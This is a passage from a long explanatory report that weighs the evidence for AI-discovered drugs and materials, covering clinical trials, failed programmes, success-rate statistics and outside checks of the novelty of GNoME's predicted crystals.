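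An ageing clock's reading is a proxy measure, and nobody has shown that lowering it makes people live longer or stay healthier. IPF involves inflammation and scarring, which also become more common with age, so a drug that reduced scarring in the lungs could lower the reading without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. Insilico also used ageing clocks to help choose TNIK, so a change in a clock is weaker confirmation than a change in something the company hadn't selected for. Insilico says its related laboratory work does not establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing treatment. The 52 weeks of lung measurements in Phase III will be far better evidence of benefit to patients, although survival data would be better still.

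### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much further along. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme inside immune cells that passes on signals that lead to skin inflammation in psoriasis. TYK2 was already a well-supported target when Nimbus began work. Some people inherit a less active version of the enzyme and are less likely to get psoriasis. In 2022 the FDA approved another TYK2 pill, deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu. Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus for $4 billion upfront.

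Doctors measure psoriasis with a score called PASI, which combines how much skin is affected with how red, thick and scaly it is. In December 2025 Takeda reported two large Phase III trials comparing zasocitinib with a placebo and an older pill, apremilast. After 16 weeks, more than half of the patients on zasocitinib had PASI scores that had improved by at least 90%, and about 30% had completely clear skin (PASI 100).

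The more informative trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that zasocitinib had worked better, and *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* (Chu) described the difference as statistically significant. The detailed results came that autumn. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. That is about one more patient with completely clear skin for every four or five who took zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib.

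Clear skin is close to the outcome psoriasis patients want, whereas a clock reading or a shrinking tumour can be a distant proxy. But sixteen weeks is a short time to study a disease that lasts for decades, and rare side effects may appear only after many more people have taken the drug.

Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, attributes the result to how selectively zasocitinib acts on TYK2 and how long it blocks the immune signal IL-23. This is plausible, and Nimbus did set out to make a selective molecule. But the trial compared two drugs at particular doses, so it cannot separate the effect of the molecule's design from that of the dose.

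This is also the closest the field has to a comparison between a drug designed mainly by computer and one that chemists found by more conventional means, since both act on the same enzyme in the same disease. But it is only one pair of drugs, and Nimbus had the advantage of working after the older drug had shown that blocking TYK2 in this way could be effective.

HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that Takeda's application to the FDA draws on Phase III data from nearly 3,000 people and has priority review, which shortens the agency's target time for a decision. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the decision in mid-March 2027. If the FDA approves the drug, patients will gain a better pill, but the gain over their alternatives is smaller than the comparison with placebo suggests. Deucravacitinib already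 exists, the strongest injected drugs clear the skin of many patients, and Alumis is developing another TYK2 pill, envudeucitinib.

### Intismeran

Intismeran, from Moderna and Merck, is a cancer vaccine made separately for each patient with the help of AI. Some mutations in tumour cells produce abnormal protein fragments that the immune system can recognise. The makers identify a patient's mutations by sequencing DNA from the tumour and from healthy cells. An algorithm then predicts which fragments the tumour makes and which of those the patient's cells will display on their surface, where immune cells can find them, and selects up to 34. The vaccine is a strand of messenger RNA that carries the instructions for those fragments, so the patient's body makes them and learns to attack cells that have them.

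Prediction matters here because a tumour can have hundreds of mutations, and most of them provoke no useful immune response. The set of surface molecules that display fragments also differs from person to person, so a list of fragments that works for one patient may be useless to another. Laboratories could not test every candidate for each patient in time. Researchers instead use a specialised scientific model, which works without a chatbot and is trained on laboratory measurements of which fragments stick to which surface molecules.

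The Phase IIb trial enrolled 157 patients whose melanoma had been removed by surgery but had a high risk of returning. All of them received pembrolizumab, a standard immune drug sold by Merck as Keytruda, and two-thirds also received the vaccine. After about two years, the cancer had returned or the patient had died in 24 of 107 patients (22%) with the vaccine and 20 of 50 (40%) without it. The estimated reduction in risk was 44%, but the confidence interval just included no effect. After five years of follow-up, the companies reported a 49% reduction, with a confidence interval that excluded no effect. Patients and doctors knew who was getting the vaccine, which could have influenced how they judged borderline cases.

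The Phase III trial makes the same comparison in about 1,100 patients and uses a placebo, so it is a much better test of whether the vaccine delays the cancer's return. But in both trials the comparison group received no vaccine, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of the messenger RNA, the fatty particles that carry it, the number of doses and the choice of fragments. To measure the algorithm's contribution, Moderna would have to give some patients a vaccine with fragments chosen by a simpler method. Such a trial would be hard to justify to patients who might get the worse version, and it would need to be very large because the difference may be modest.

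The vaccine's Phase IIb trial enrolled its first patient in July 2019, three years before the date Transformer gave for the first human trial.

### Programmes that stopped

Drugs with an AI label have failed for different reasons, and some of these are more informative about AI than others.

BEN-2293, an eczema ointment from BenevolentAI, may be the clearest example of an AI idea that was tested in patients and failed. The company's software searched a large database of relationships among genes, proteins, diseases and published findings, and identified a family of receptors called Trk as a target. The company expected that blocking them would relieve both itch and inflammation. In a Phase IIa trial of about 90 patients, the ointment was safe but did no better than placebo on either symptom. Either the receptors matter less in eczema than the software's ranking implied, or too little of the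 drug reached them through the skin. The company declined after the results were reported in April 2023.

Recursion's best-known failure, REC-994, came from an image-based search for drugs to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. The company grew out of work on the disease at the University of Utah. Researchers switched off one of the genes behind the disease in human cells and photographed the cells. Software then compared pictures of these cells treated with about 2,100 known compounds, looking for any that made them look healthy again. One of the compounds it selected became REC-994. The AI's contribution was to find a use for an existing molecule.

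REC-994 then went into a Phase II trial with 62 patients, who took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The trial met its main goal, safety. In September 2024 Recursion reported that brain scans suggested smaller lesions at the higher dose, but neither patients nor doctors noticed an improvement. The trend on the scans did not last when the company followed the patients for longer, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. The scans were only a proxy for patients' health, as was the appearance of cells in a dish, which the drug had also improved.

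Recursion dropped two other drugs at the same time. REC-2282, for tumours linked to an inherited disorder, failed an interim check of whether its trial could still succeed. REC-3964, for a gut infection, faced competition from improved treatments. The second case has little bearing on whether Recursion's method works, although a company's later explanation for stopping a drug can be incomplete.

SGR-2921 is the most serious case. Schrödinger, which makes software for simulating molecules, designed it to block CDC7, an enzyme that cancer cells need to copy their DNA, and tested it in a Phase I trial in people with acute myeloid leukaemia that had come back or resisted treatment. In August 2025 the company ended the programme after judging that the drug had contributed to two deaths. It had seen some signs of activity against the cancer, but concluded that the drug would be hard to combine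 safely with others. Patients in such trials are very ill, and deaths occur with conventional drugs too. But good simulations of how tightly a molecule binds to its target do not predict all its other effects in a patient.

Exscientia designed DSP-1181, the molecule behind Hopkins's 2020 forecast, in 12 months as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its Japanese partner, now called Sumitomo Pharma, abandoned the drug after Phase I because it did not meet the criteria set for it, so the fast design did not benefit patients. In 2023 Exscientia also stopped EXS-21546, a cancer drug, because it doubted that patients could tolerate a dose high enough to work. Both drugs were new molecules for known targets.

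### Which of these count as AI-discovered?

The dispute over the label "AI-discovered" centres on zasocitinib. The table shows what the software contributed in each case and whether researchers had already linked the target to the disease.

| Drug | Disease | What the software did | Was the target already linked to the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Ranked the target first and generated the molecule | No |
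| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Proposed the target | Partly |
| REC-994 | Brain blood vessel disease | Selected an existing molecule from images of cells | The screen did not start from a target |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Simulated and ranked candidate molecules | Yes |
| SGR-2921 | Leukaemia | Simulated and ranked candidate molecules | Yes |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped to design the molecule | Yes |
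| Intismeran | Melanoma | Selects fragments for each patient's vaccine | Does not apply |

There are two arguments against crediting AI with zasocitinib. First, human genetics had already pointed to its target, TYK2, and another company's drug for that target had reached patients, so no AI was needed to discover the biology. Second, much of the work used physics-based simulation, which calculates the forces between the atoms of a protein, a candidate molecule and the surrounding water to estimate how replacing one part of the molecule would change how tightly it binds. These simulations apply equations that scientists wrote down, whereas machine-learning models find patterns in examples. Computational chemists were running such simulations long before anyone called them AI.

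People who would count the drug as an AI result can reply that Nimbus also used machine learning, to sort through many more candidates than it could simulate in detail. They can also ask why the type of mathematics should matter, since patients benefit either way if software let a small company find a better molecule than a large one had found by older methods. This is a fair point about the value of computers in chemistry, but it is much weaker support for claims about today's AI, because the most distinctive part of the work may not have used AI.

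Commercial interests affect the choice of definition. Zhavoronkov says rentosertib is the kind of success that matters because it isn't one of the "me-better molecules for known targets". His company benefits from a strict definition, under which rentosertib has few rivals, while a company that sells simulation software benefits from a broad one. Tummino's refusal of the title of first AI drug is more persuasive because Nimbus could have gained from it.

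The definition of an AI-discovered drug should at least be the same for successes and failures. Nimbus worked on the psoriasis pill zasocitinib with Schrödinger, whose simulation software also produced the leukaemia drug SGR-2921. If zasocitinib counts as a success for AI, SGR-2921 has to count as a failure. Under the strict definition, in which AI supplies both a new target and a new molecule, only rentosertib qualifies, and the evidence that it helps patients comes from a 12-week trial in which 18 people took the dose that seemed to work. Under the broad definition, the field may get its first US approval in March 2027 with zasocitinib, which needed neither a frontier model nor a new idea about the disease.

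## Success rates across many drugs

Most drugs fail whether or not AI helped to make them, so a few AI-labelled successes and failures cannot show whether AI improves the odds. Researchers therefore list many drugs that AI helped to discover, look up how each one did in each trial phase, and divide the number that succeeded by the number with a result. They then compare this success rate with the rate for other drugs.

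Success rates depend on what researchers count and how they define success. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) defines a programme as one drug for one disease, so a drug tested in three diseases counts three times. Other researchers count each drug once. Researchers must also decide which drugs to label as AI drugs, whether success means meeting a trial's aims or moving to the next phase, and how to treat drugs that their owners dropped without giving a reason.

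### Three counts

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, published the first estimate in 2024. Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, which built their research around AI from the start. They found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of AI in kidney disease. These included new molecules and vaccines found with AI, drugs aimed at targets that AI had identified, and existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. About half of the trials were in cancer.

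By December 2023, 24 of the compounds had completed Phase I and 21 had succeeded, a rate of 87.5%. BCG reported this as 80–90%, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. Only ten had Phase II results, and four of those had succeeded.

Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented a larger count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). Their analysis covered the whole industry, not only cancer drugs. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), they identified 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

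These are counts of drugs that finished a phase, whether or not they succeeded in it. The 60 out of 117 is not a Phase I success rate of 51%, because many of the other drugs are probably still in their first trial. BCG counted ten drugs with Phase II results at the end of 2023, while Haque and colleagues counted only eight, more than two years later and from a longer list. The count cannot fall if the definitions stay the same, so the two teams must have defined "AI" or "completed" differently.

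The third count, IQVIA's comparison of small companies, found a 75% Phase I success rate for AI-enabled programmes and level Phase II rates for AI-enabled and other programmes. It is the most careful of the three because it has a comparison group of similar companies and IQVIA verified AI's involvement instead of relying on the companies' claims. Too few programmes had reached the end of Phase III to analyse. Roland gives neither the number of AI programmes nor the comparison group's exact rate, so readers cannot work out how much of the 75% might be due to chance.

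Roland makes a good argument that the Phase I advantage is real. If AI companies were only rushing weak drugs into trials, those drugs would fail in Phase II, and the group's Phase II success rate would fall below that of its peers. No such drop has appeared, though a moderate one would be hard to detect in a small group.

IQVIA found industry-wide success rates unchanged from the year before, but this is weak evidence against AI. If AI-enabled programmes made up 5% of Phase I, and 75% of them passed instead of 47%, the industry average would rise by only 1.4 percentage points, which is no more than its ordinary variation. IQVIA's index of clinical productivity rose in 2024, mainly because more drugs passed Phase III. The IQVIA Institute found that the improvement did not last into 2025, when trials took longer and the gaps between trials grew by three months.

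### What ten drugs can show

BCG's Phase II figure of 40% comes from four successes in ten. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, is 17% to 69% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. This range includes both the industry average of 28% for 2014–2023 and double that average, so the result is compatible with AI having no effect on Phase II success rates or doubling them.

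If AI made no difference and each drug had a 28% chance of passing, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

Commentators have nonetheless interpreted the same four successful drugs differently. The kidney disease review puts the 40% success rate within the industry's usual range. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data company PitchBook counted it as an improvement on an average of 29%, but noted that it was based on only ten trials.

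The Phase I result is firmer. For 21 successes in 24, the interval runs from 69% to 96%, entirely above the historical range BCG used. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the choice of drugs might.

Researchers would need Phase II results from about 115 drugs to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 40% from one of 28%. That is almost as many drugs as Haque and colleagues found in human trials at any stage.

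A fair comparison also has to count both groups of drugs in the same way. Suppose a company tests a drug in two diseases, with an independent 28% chance of success in each. Counting the drug as a success if either trial works gives an expected success rate of 48%, while counting each disease as a separate programme gives 28%. The published averages from Chancellor's work for Citeline count programmes, so a rate per drug can look much better than those averages even when the drugs are no better.

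### Which drugs get counted

No public register identifies AI-discovered drugs. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells advice on AI to drug companies, points out that neither the FDA's approval records nor ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US register of trials, marks them. Each count therefore depends on the counter's own rules, and usually on what companies say about themselves. One tracker, Medspark, put the number of AI-designed programmes in development at more than 173 in early 2026, while Haque and colleagues counted 117 drugs. Medspark also described a surge from about two dozen in late 2023, but BCG had already found 75 compounds by then. Two dozen is close to the 24 that had completed Phase I by that time, so at least part of the surge may come from comparing drugs that had completed Phase I with all programmes in development.

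*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* makes a similar criticism of BCG's sample. AI provided only the starting molecule for some of the drugs and handled almost the whole discovery process for others. Many of the outcomes came from company statements instead of independent registers, and companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure.

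Drugs that AI only redirected to a new disease can inflate the Phase I success rate, because Phase I tests mainly safety and a drug that people have already taken has usually passed that test. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that such drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020, when many of the compounds that finished Phase I by 2023 would have started. They probably account for some of BCG's 21 successes, but not for the whole gap. If eight of the 24 drugs were existing ones and all eight passed, the other 16 would still have 13 successes, or 81%.

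Familiar targets could also raise the Phase I rate, because their side effects are better understood. Shaywitz, drawing on Daphne Koller's analysis, notes that the industry's pipeline nearly doubled over a decade while the number of new targets entering it each year fell sharply. AI companies are part of this trend, since most of the AI work in IQVIA's group went into designing molecules, typically for known targets.

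But familiar targets should help in Phase II as well, because someone has often already shown that acting on the protein changes the disease. If AI companies had chosen much safer targets than their peers, their Phase II success rate should also have been higher, and it was not. Either the two groups choose similar targets, in which case more of the Phase I gain is due to AI, or AI programmes did a little worse in Phase II than their targets would suggest. Comparing drugs developed with and without AI for the same targets would help to separate these possibilities, but none of the three counts includes such a comparison.

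#### Dropped programmes

Companies also stop developing drugs for reasons that don't clearly count as success or failure. In January 2026 the Japanese company Chugai dropped BRY10, the only drug in its clinical pipeline that its AI tool had helped to develop. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the company had reviewed all its data but could not disclose specific reasons (*Chugai drops only AI-assisted antibody from pipeline*). Bristol Myers Squibb dropped a drug designed by Exscientia in October 2025 during a round of cost-cutting. In early Phase I data, Absci's first AI-designed antibody lasted longer in the body than older drugs of its kind, as the company had hoped, but Absci decided not to pay for further work and looked for a partner.

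Published explanations for stopping a drug can also conflict. Exscientia said it stopped its cancer drug EXS-21546 because it doubted patients could tolerate an effective dose. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, attributes the decision to a competitor's disappointing data. Exscientia's explanation implies that its molecule failed, while the review's casts doubt on the whole approach to the disease.

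In a small sample, the success rate depends heavily on how such cases are counted. If companies had dropped another six compounds after Phase I for what they called business reasons, besides BCG's 24, leaving them out would keep the rate at 87.5%, while counting them as failures would lower it to 70%. The rate also depends on how success is defined. DSP-1181, Exscientia's drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, but went no further, so it counts as a success if the criterion is safety rather than progress to Phase II.

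#### Who does the counting

Most of the people who produce these figures have a stake in the subject. BCG advises drug companies and had earlier worked on *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023), a report for Wellcome, the British health foundation. IQVIA runs trials and sells data about them. The kidney disease review has two authors who work for Delta 4, which uses computers to find new uses for drugs. Most of the ASCO authors listed no commercial ties, but Marina Garassino listed payments from many large drug makers.

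None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the interests do not all favour optimism about AI. BCG published its weak Phase II result alongside its strong Phase I one. Insilico has more to gain from AI than any of them, yet it acknowledged in its *Nature Medicine* paper on rentosertib that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

### From phase rates to approvals

Multiplying Chancellor's industry averages for each stage gives a drug entering trials a 6.7% chance of approval. The table compares that with the chance calculated from the rates reported for AI-discovered drugs. Every row uses the industry averages for Phase III (55.0%) and for the approval application (91.8%), because AI-discovered drugs have no record at those stages yet.

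| Case | Phase I | Phase II | Chance of approval | Drugs entering trials for each approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average, 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 6.7% | 15 |
| IQVIA's Phase I rate for AI programmes | 75.0% | 28.0% | 10.6% | 9 |
| BCG's rates | 87.5% | 40.0% | 17.7% | 6 |
| BCG's Phase I rate, low end for Phase II | 87.5% | 17% | 7.5% | 13 |
| BCG's Phase I rate, high end for Phase II | 87.5% | 69% | 30.5% | 3 |

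Santoro reports that BCG did a similar calculation and concluded that AI roughly doubles the chance of approval, from 5–10% to 9–18%. The central estimate in the table is at the top of the 9–18% range. That range means little, because changing only the Phase II rate, within limits that the ten drugs allow, moves the result from almost no improvement to more than a fourfold one, as the last two rows show.

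The multiplication also assumes that success in Phase I and success in Phase II are independent, so that drugs that would once have failed Phase I do as well as the others in Phase II. But Phase I often removes drugs that would have failed later anyway. The industry's Phase I success rate fell as more companies began to look for signs of effect there, so a high rate could mean that AI companies make safer molecules or that they run more traditional Phase I trials. If they run more traditional trials, more of the failures would come in Phase II, and the gain in the second row would shrink.

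### How much time faster discovery saves

AI's clearest advantage is speed before clinical trials begin. BioSpace cites a survey by ICON, a company that runs clinical trials, in which Insilico took 12 to 18 months for each of 22 drug candidates to go from starting a project to naming a candidate for laboratory and animal safety tests. This usually takes two and a half to four years, which is one to three years longer.

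Getting a drug from first research to approval takes 10 to 15 years. Saving two years would shorten that by 13% to 20%. Saving one to three years gives a wider range, from 7% (one year off 15) to 30% (three years off 10). Santoro's figure of four to six years for traditional discovery would give a larger saving, so part of the disagreement over how much time AI saves is about how long traditional discovery took.

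ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) puts the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years, so patients would still wait that long even if software could find a drug instantly and no safety tests were needed before the first human trial. The extra three months that IQVIA found between trials in 2025 would cancel an eighth of a two-year saving.

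### Why Phase II matters most

In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (*Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, 2026), Andreas Bender and colleagues examined which part of drug development would benefit most from improvement. According to co-author Shaywitz, they modelled equivalent gains in speed, cost and the chance of success at different stages. Improving the chance of success in clinical trials had the greatest effect, especially around Phase II.

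Raising any phase's success rate by a tenth of its value raises the overall chance of approval by a tenth. But Phase II has the lowest success rate, so it has the most room to improve, and a percentage point added there raises the chance of approval more than a point added in another phase. Failures in Phase II are also expensive. The next table shows the effect of raising the success rate of one phase at a time by ten percentage points. It uses Santoro's average costs of $4 million, $13 million and $20 million for one study in Phases I, II and III, and includes the studies of all the drugs that fail.

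| Change | Chance of approval | Trial spending for each approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | $191 million |
| Phase I, 47.3% to 57.3% | 8.1% | $181 million |
| Phase II, 28% to 38% | 9.1% | $151 million |
| Phase III, 55% to 65% | 7.9% | $162 million |

Real spending is far higher, because companies usually run several studies in a phase and must also pay for discovery and the cost of capital over many years. More realistic costs probably wouldn't change the ranking. Raising the Phase II success rate by ten percentage points cuts trial spending about four times as much as the same gain in Phase I, the only phase where the evidence so far favours AI.

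Bender and colleagues argue that AI work has concentrated in the wrong place. Most of it goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data is plentiful there and laboratories can check answers quickly. They call clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited" and borrow the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They recommend testing an AI model by whether it changes decisions, such as which weak programme a company stops, since two models with the same accuracy score can be useful for very different purposes.

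The history of the field supports their caution. Genetic engineering, genomics and robotic screening each gave researchers powerful new tools, but the industry's overall productivity did not clearly improve. Jack Scannell, another co-author, is known for "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the finding that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell steadily for decades. This history makes it less likely that AI will have a large effect, but does not rule it out.

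AI used in early research could still improve success in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* distinguishes Phase I, which mainly tests the molecule, from Phase II, which tests the biological idea behind it. On this view, AI can now help make good molecules but cannot yet identify which proteins matter. However, Shaywitz notes that drugs also fail in Phase II because too little of the drug reaches the tissue or because it does not fully block its target, which are faults in the molecule. Zasocitinib's advantage over an older drug for the same target suggests how much a better molecule can do. Choosing a target with strong evidence that it drives the disease also improves the odds, and AI might help with that. Bender and colleagues' model shows where a gain would be most valuable, but not which tools could produce it.

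### Are the programmes too young to judge?

Defenders of AI reply that it is too early to judge. Drug development is slow whatever tools a company uses, and Rogelberg points out that regulators intend it to be slow to make sure drugs are safe. Haque and colleagues found a median of 6.5 years between a company's founding and its first Phase I trial. Adding ITIF's 10.5 years from Phase I to approval gives about 17 years. A typical AI company founded in 2015 would therefore win its first approval in about 2032, even if its first drug succeeded.

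The reply is a good one for approvals, because an industry this young should not be expected to have many, and the lack of them is weak evidence of whether AI works. Few candidates have reached Phase III either. Those that have include rentosertib, zasocitinib and GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines that began its Phase III programme of about 1,600 patients in December 2025.

Scientists used the software of several years ago to design most of the drugs that now have Phase II results. Today's success rates therefore reflect AI from about 2020 or earlier, and such rates will always lag behind the technology by about that many years.

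The data are too immature to show either that AI has failed in Phase II or that it doubles the chance of approval. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary on BCG's website, Jayanth wrote that benefits "are beginning to manifest in clinical trials" and hoped for more in Phases II and III. The Phase I success rate supports the claim of early benefits, but nothing yet supports the hope for later phases.

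If three-quarters of the 117 drugs that Haque and colleagues counted pass Phase I, about 88 will go on to Phase II, fewer than the roughly 115 needed to detect a rise in the Phase II success rate from 28% to 40%. More drugs will have to enter trials and complete both phases, so a firm answer is unlikely before about 2030.

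## Re-checks of claimed new materials

Researchers can check a claim about new materials much sooner than one about new drugs, because developers usually publish their lists of predicted crystals, and any chemist can compare the entries with crystals that laboratories have already made. Outside researchers have done this for GNoME from Google DeepMind, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and MatterGen from Microsoft, and in each case they disputed how much was new.

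### How GNoME finds crystals

GNoME, short for Graph Networks for Materials Exploration, searches for inorganic crystals, solids in which atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. Software proposes candidates, mostly by taking known crystals and swapping some elements for similar ones. This produced more than a billion structures. A second route starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements of its atoms.
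2. A neural network that treats a crystal as a web of neighbouring atoms estimates each candidate's energy, and the software drops the unpromising ones.
3. Density functional theory (DFT), the slower quantum-mechanical calculation, gives the energies of the remaining candidates.
4. Those energies join the training data, the network retrains, and the loop starts again.

The first network learned from about 69,000 materials in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Fewer than 6% of the full structures it recommended passed the DFT check at the start, but more than 80% did after six rounds. This is a large gain in efficiency, since DFT is the step that takes the most computation. But the network learned from DFT results, so the 80% measures how well it predicts the calculation, not how many of the crystals a laboratory could make.

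Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which competing compounds are known. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom, measured relative to the pure elements. Someone then proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of (2 × −0.50 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = −0.25 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.30 eV per atom, it is lower in energy than that mixture, so it is predicted to be stable. At −0.20 eV, it would tend to break down into the mixture.

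Suppose a later search finds A₂B, with an energy of −0.45 eV per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could then form A₂B and one atom of A, with an average energy of (3 × −0.45 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ −0.34 eV per atom. This is lower than A₃B's −0.30 eV, so A₃B is no longer stable, even though its own energy has not changed.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures with lower energies than any mixture of compounds in the earlier databases, but about 381,000 were still stable when Merchant and colleagues compared them with one another as well. GNoME's crystals also displaced at least 5,000 that the older databases had listed as stable, and future searches could displace GNoME's in turn. Predicted stability also depends on the version of DFT. With a more accurate version, 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements remained stable, compared with 90% in the Materials Project.

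### "800 years" of knowledge

Merchant and colleagues called their result an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity, from 48,000 to 421,000. Google's announcement described the 2.2 million structures as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*.

The 800-year figure probably came from a simple division. Earlier calculations had raised the number of known stable crystals from 20,000 to 48,000. If that gain of 28,000 took about ten years, 2.2 million more would take 786 years at that pace. The same calculation for the 381,000 crystals that survived the final comparison gives 136 years. Both figures would be based on the pace of earlier computer predictions, not the pace at which chemists make or use new compounds.

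The paper's best evidence for GNoME is that 736 of its predictions match crystals other researchers had made independently. The matches show that GNoME can identify crystals that really exist, but those crystals don't count as a gain from GNoME because they were made without it. The matches are only 0.2% of the 381,000 predictions, but the rest can't be counted as failures because nobody has tried to make most of them.

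### Novelty, credibility and utility

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) assessed whether the compounds GNoME predicted were credible (a laboratory could make them), novel (more than trivial variations on known compounds) and supported by some evidence of a use. Cheetham and Seshadri, chemists who have spent decades making new compounds, read the first 250 entries in a public subset of the results, then drew ten at random from the full list, which by then had 384,870 entries.

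Some entries are impractical as materials. The list has 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the main actinium isotope. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up about 11% of the list and would be easy to remove.

Disorder is a much harder problem to fix. In many crystals, two or more elements are spread at random over the same kind of position. Rare-earth metals often do this because their atoms are so alike. The DFT calculations behind GNoME describe a small repeating block at absolute zero, so they assign each element a fixed place. They also leave out entropy, which favours mixing at furnace temperatures. As a result, GNoME can predict a "new" ordered crystal that would form in the furnace as a known, mixed one. GNoME's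 TbSmSeO₂, for example, has terbium and samarium in separate positions. If they share positions, as Cheetham and Seshadri expect, the compound has the same structure as one that chemists described in 1960.

Artificial ordering makes crystals less symmetrical, so symmetry can be used to test GNoME's whole list. The four most common symmetry types in the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they account for about 34% of entries. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is the main record of crystals that laboratories have measured. Only one of its 24 most common symmetry types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of entries. This difference is difficult to explain unless a large share of GNoME's entries have the wrong arrangement of atoms.

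Cheetham and Seshadri found a known relative in the ICSD for each of the ten random entries, but ten is a small sample. Even if 26% of the list had no known relative, a random draw of ten would miss all of those entries about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from none to 100,000 entries having no known relative.

The two chemists found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Nobody had shown that any of the listed compounds did anything useful. The battery materials that Merchant and colleagues highlighted contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to make a compound unstable in a working battery. The chemists still thought that the approach was sound, most of the overall compositions were credible, and the list must contain some strikingly new compounds.

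Google DeepMind told 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It said that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. The point about design fairly answers some of the criticism, since Cheetham and Seshadri themselves count a new composition in a known structure as a worthwhile discovery. But it doesn't answer the objection about disorder or explain entries such as H₂O₁₁. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high-school students could see that H₂O₁₁ was wrong.

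### Duplicates and calls for retraction

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Chawla (2025), in the Chemical & Engineering News article *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, reported on a check for duplicates by Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues. They compare crystals by the distances between atoms, because the same crystal can be described in many ways in a computer file. In GNoME's database they found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, 43 triplets and one set of four. They also estimated that more than 10% of the stable structures may be near-duplicates of existing crystals. By then critics were calling for the retraction of the GNoME paper, which had about 1,000 citations.

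The exact duplicates affect the claim's reliability more than its size. Removing the surplus copies would shorten the list by about 1,300 entries, or 0.3%. But Daniel Widdowson, who works with Kurlin, pointed out that replacing one element with another should shift the atoms slightly when the simulation runs, so identical positions are hard to justify. DeepMind defended the paper in 2024, before this finding.

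The 10% figure depends on how close two crystals must be to count as nearly the same. Kurlin, in *Duplicate dilemma*, argues that any fixed tolerance is arbitrary, because a long enough chain of tiny changes can turn one crystal into any other. He has an interest in this argument because he is promoting his own method. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, in an earlier article with the same main title, questioned the magazine's claim that duplicates are flooding databases. They work on the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of measured crystals that holds more than 90 entries for a single compound, known as ROY. Repeat measurements are normal in an experimental archive, but that reason for duplicates doesn't apply to a list of discoveries.

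Software can also wrongly merge different crystals. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) combines existing collections into one of 14.6 million structures, and reports that matching by a single digital fingerprint would have merged 126,578 distinct frameworks of zeolites, a family of porous minerals, into 281. The combined database also leaves disordered crystals out of its fingerprint matching, so it could fail to detect that a predicted crystal is an ordered copy of a known disordered compound. *SWORD* (2026), a method that labels ordered and disordered crystals in the same system, is meant to address this.

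### Berkeley's A-Lab

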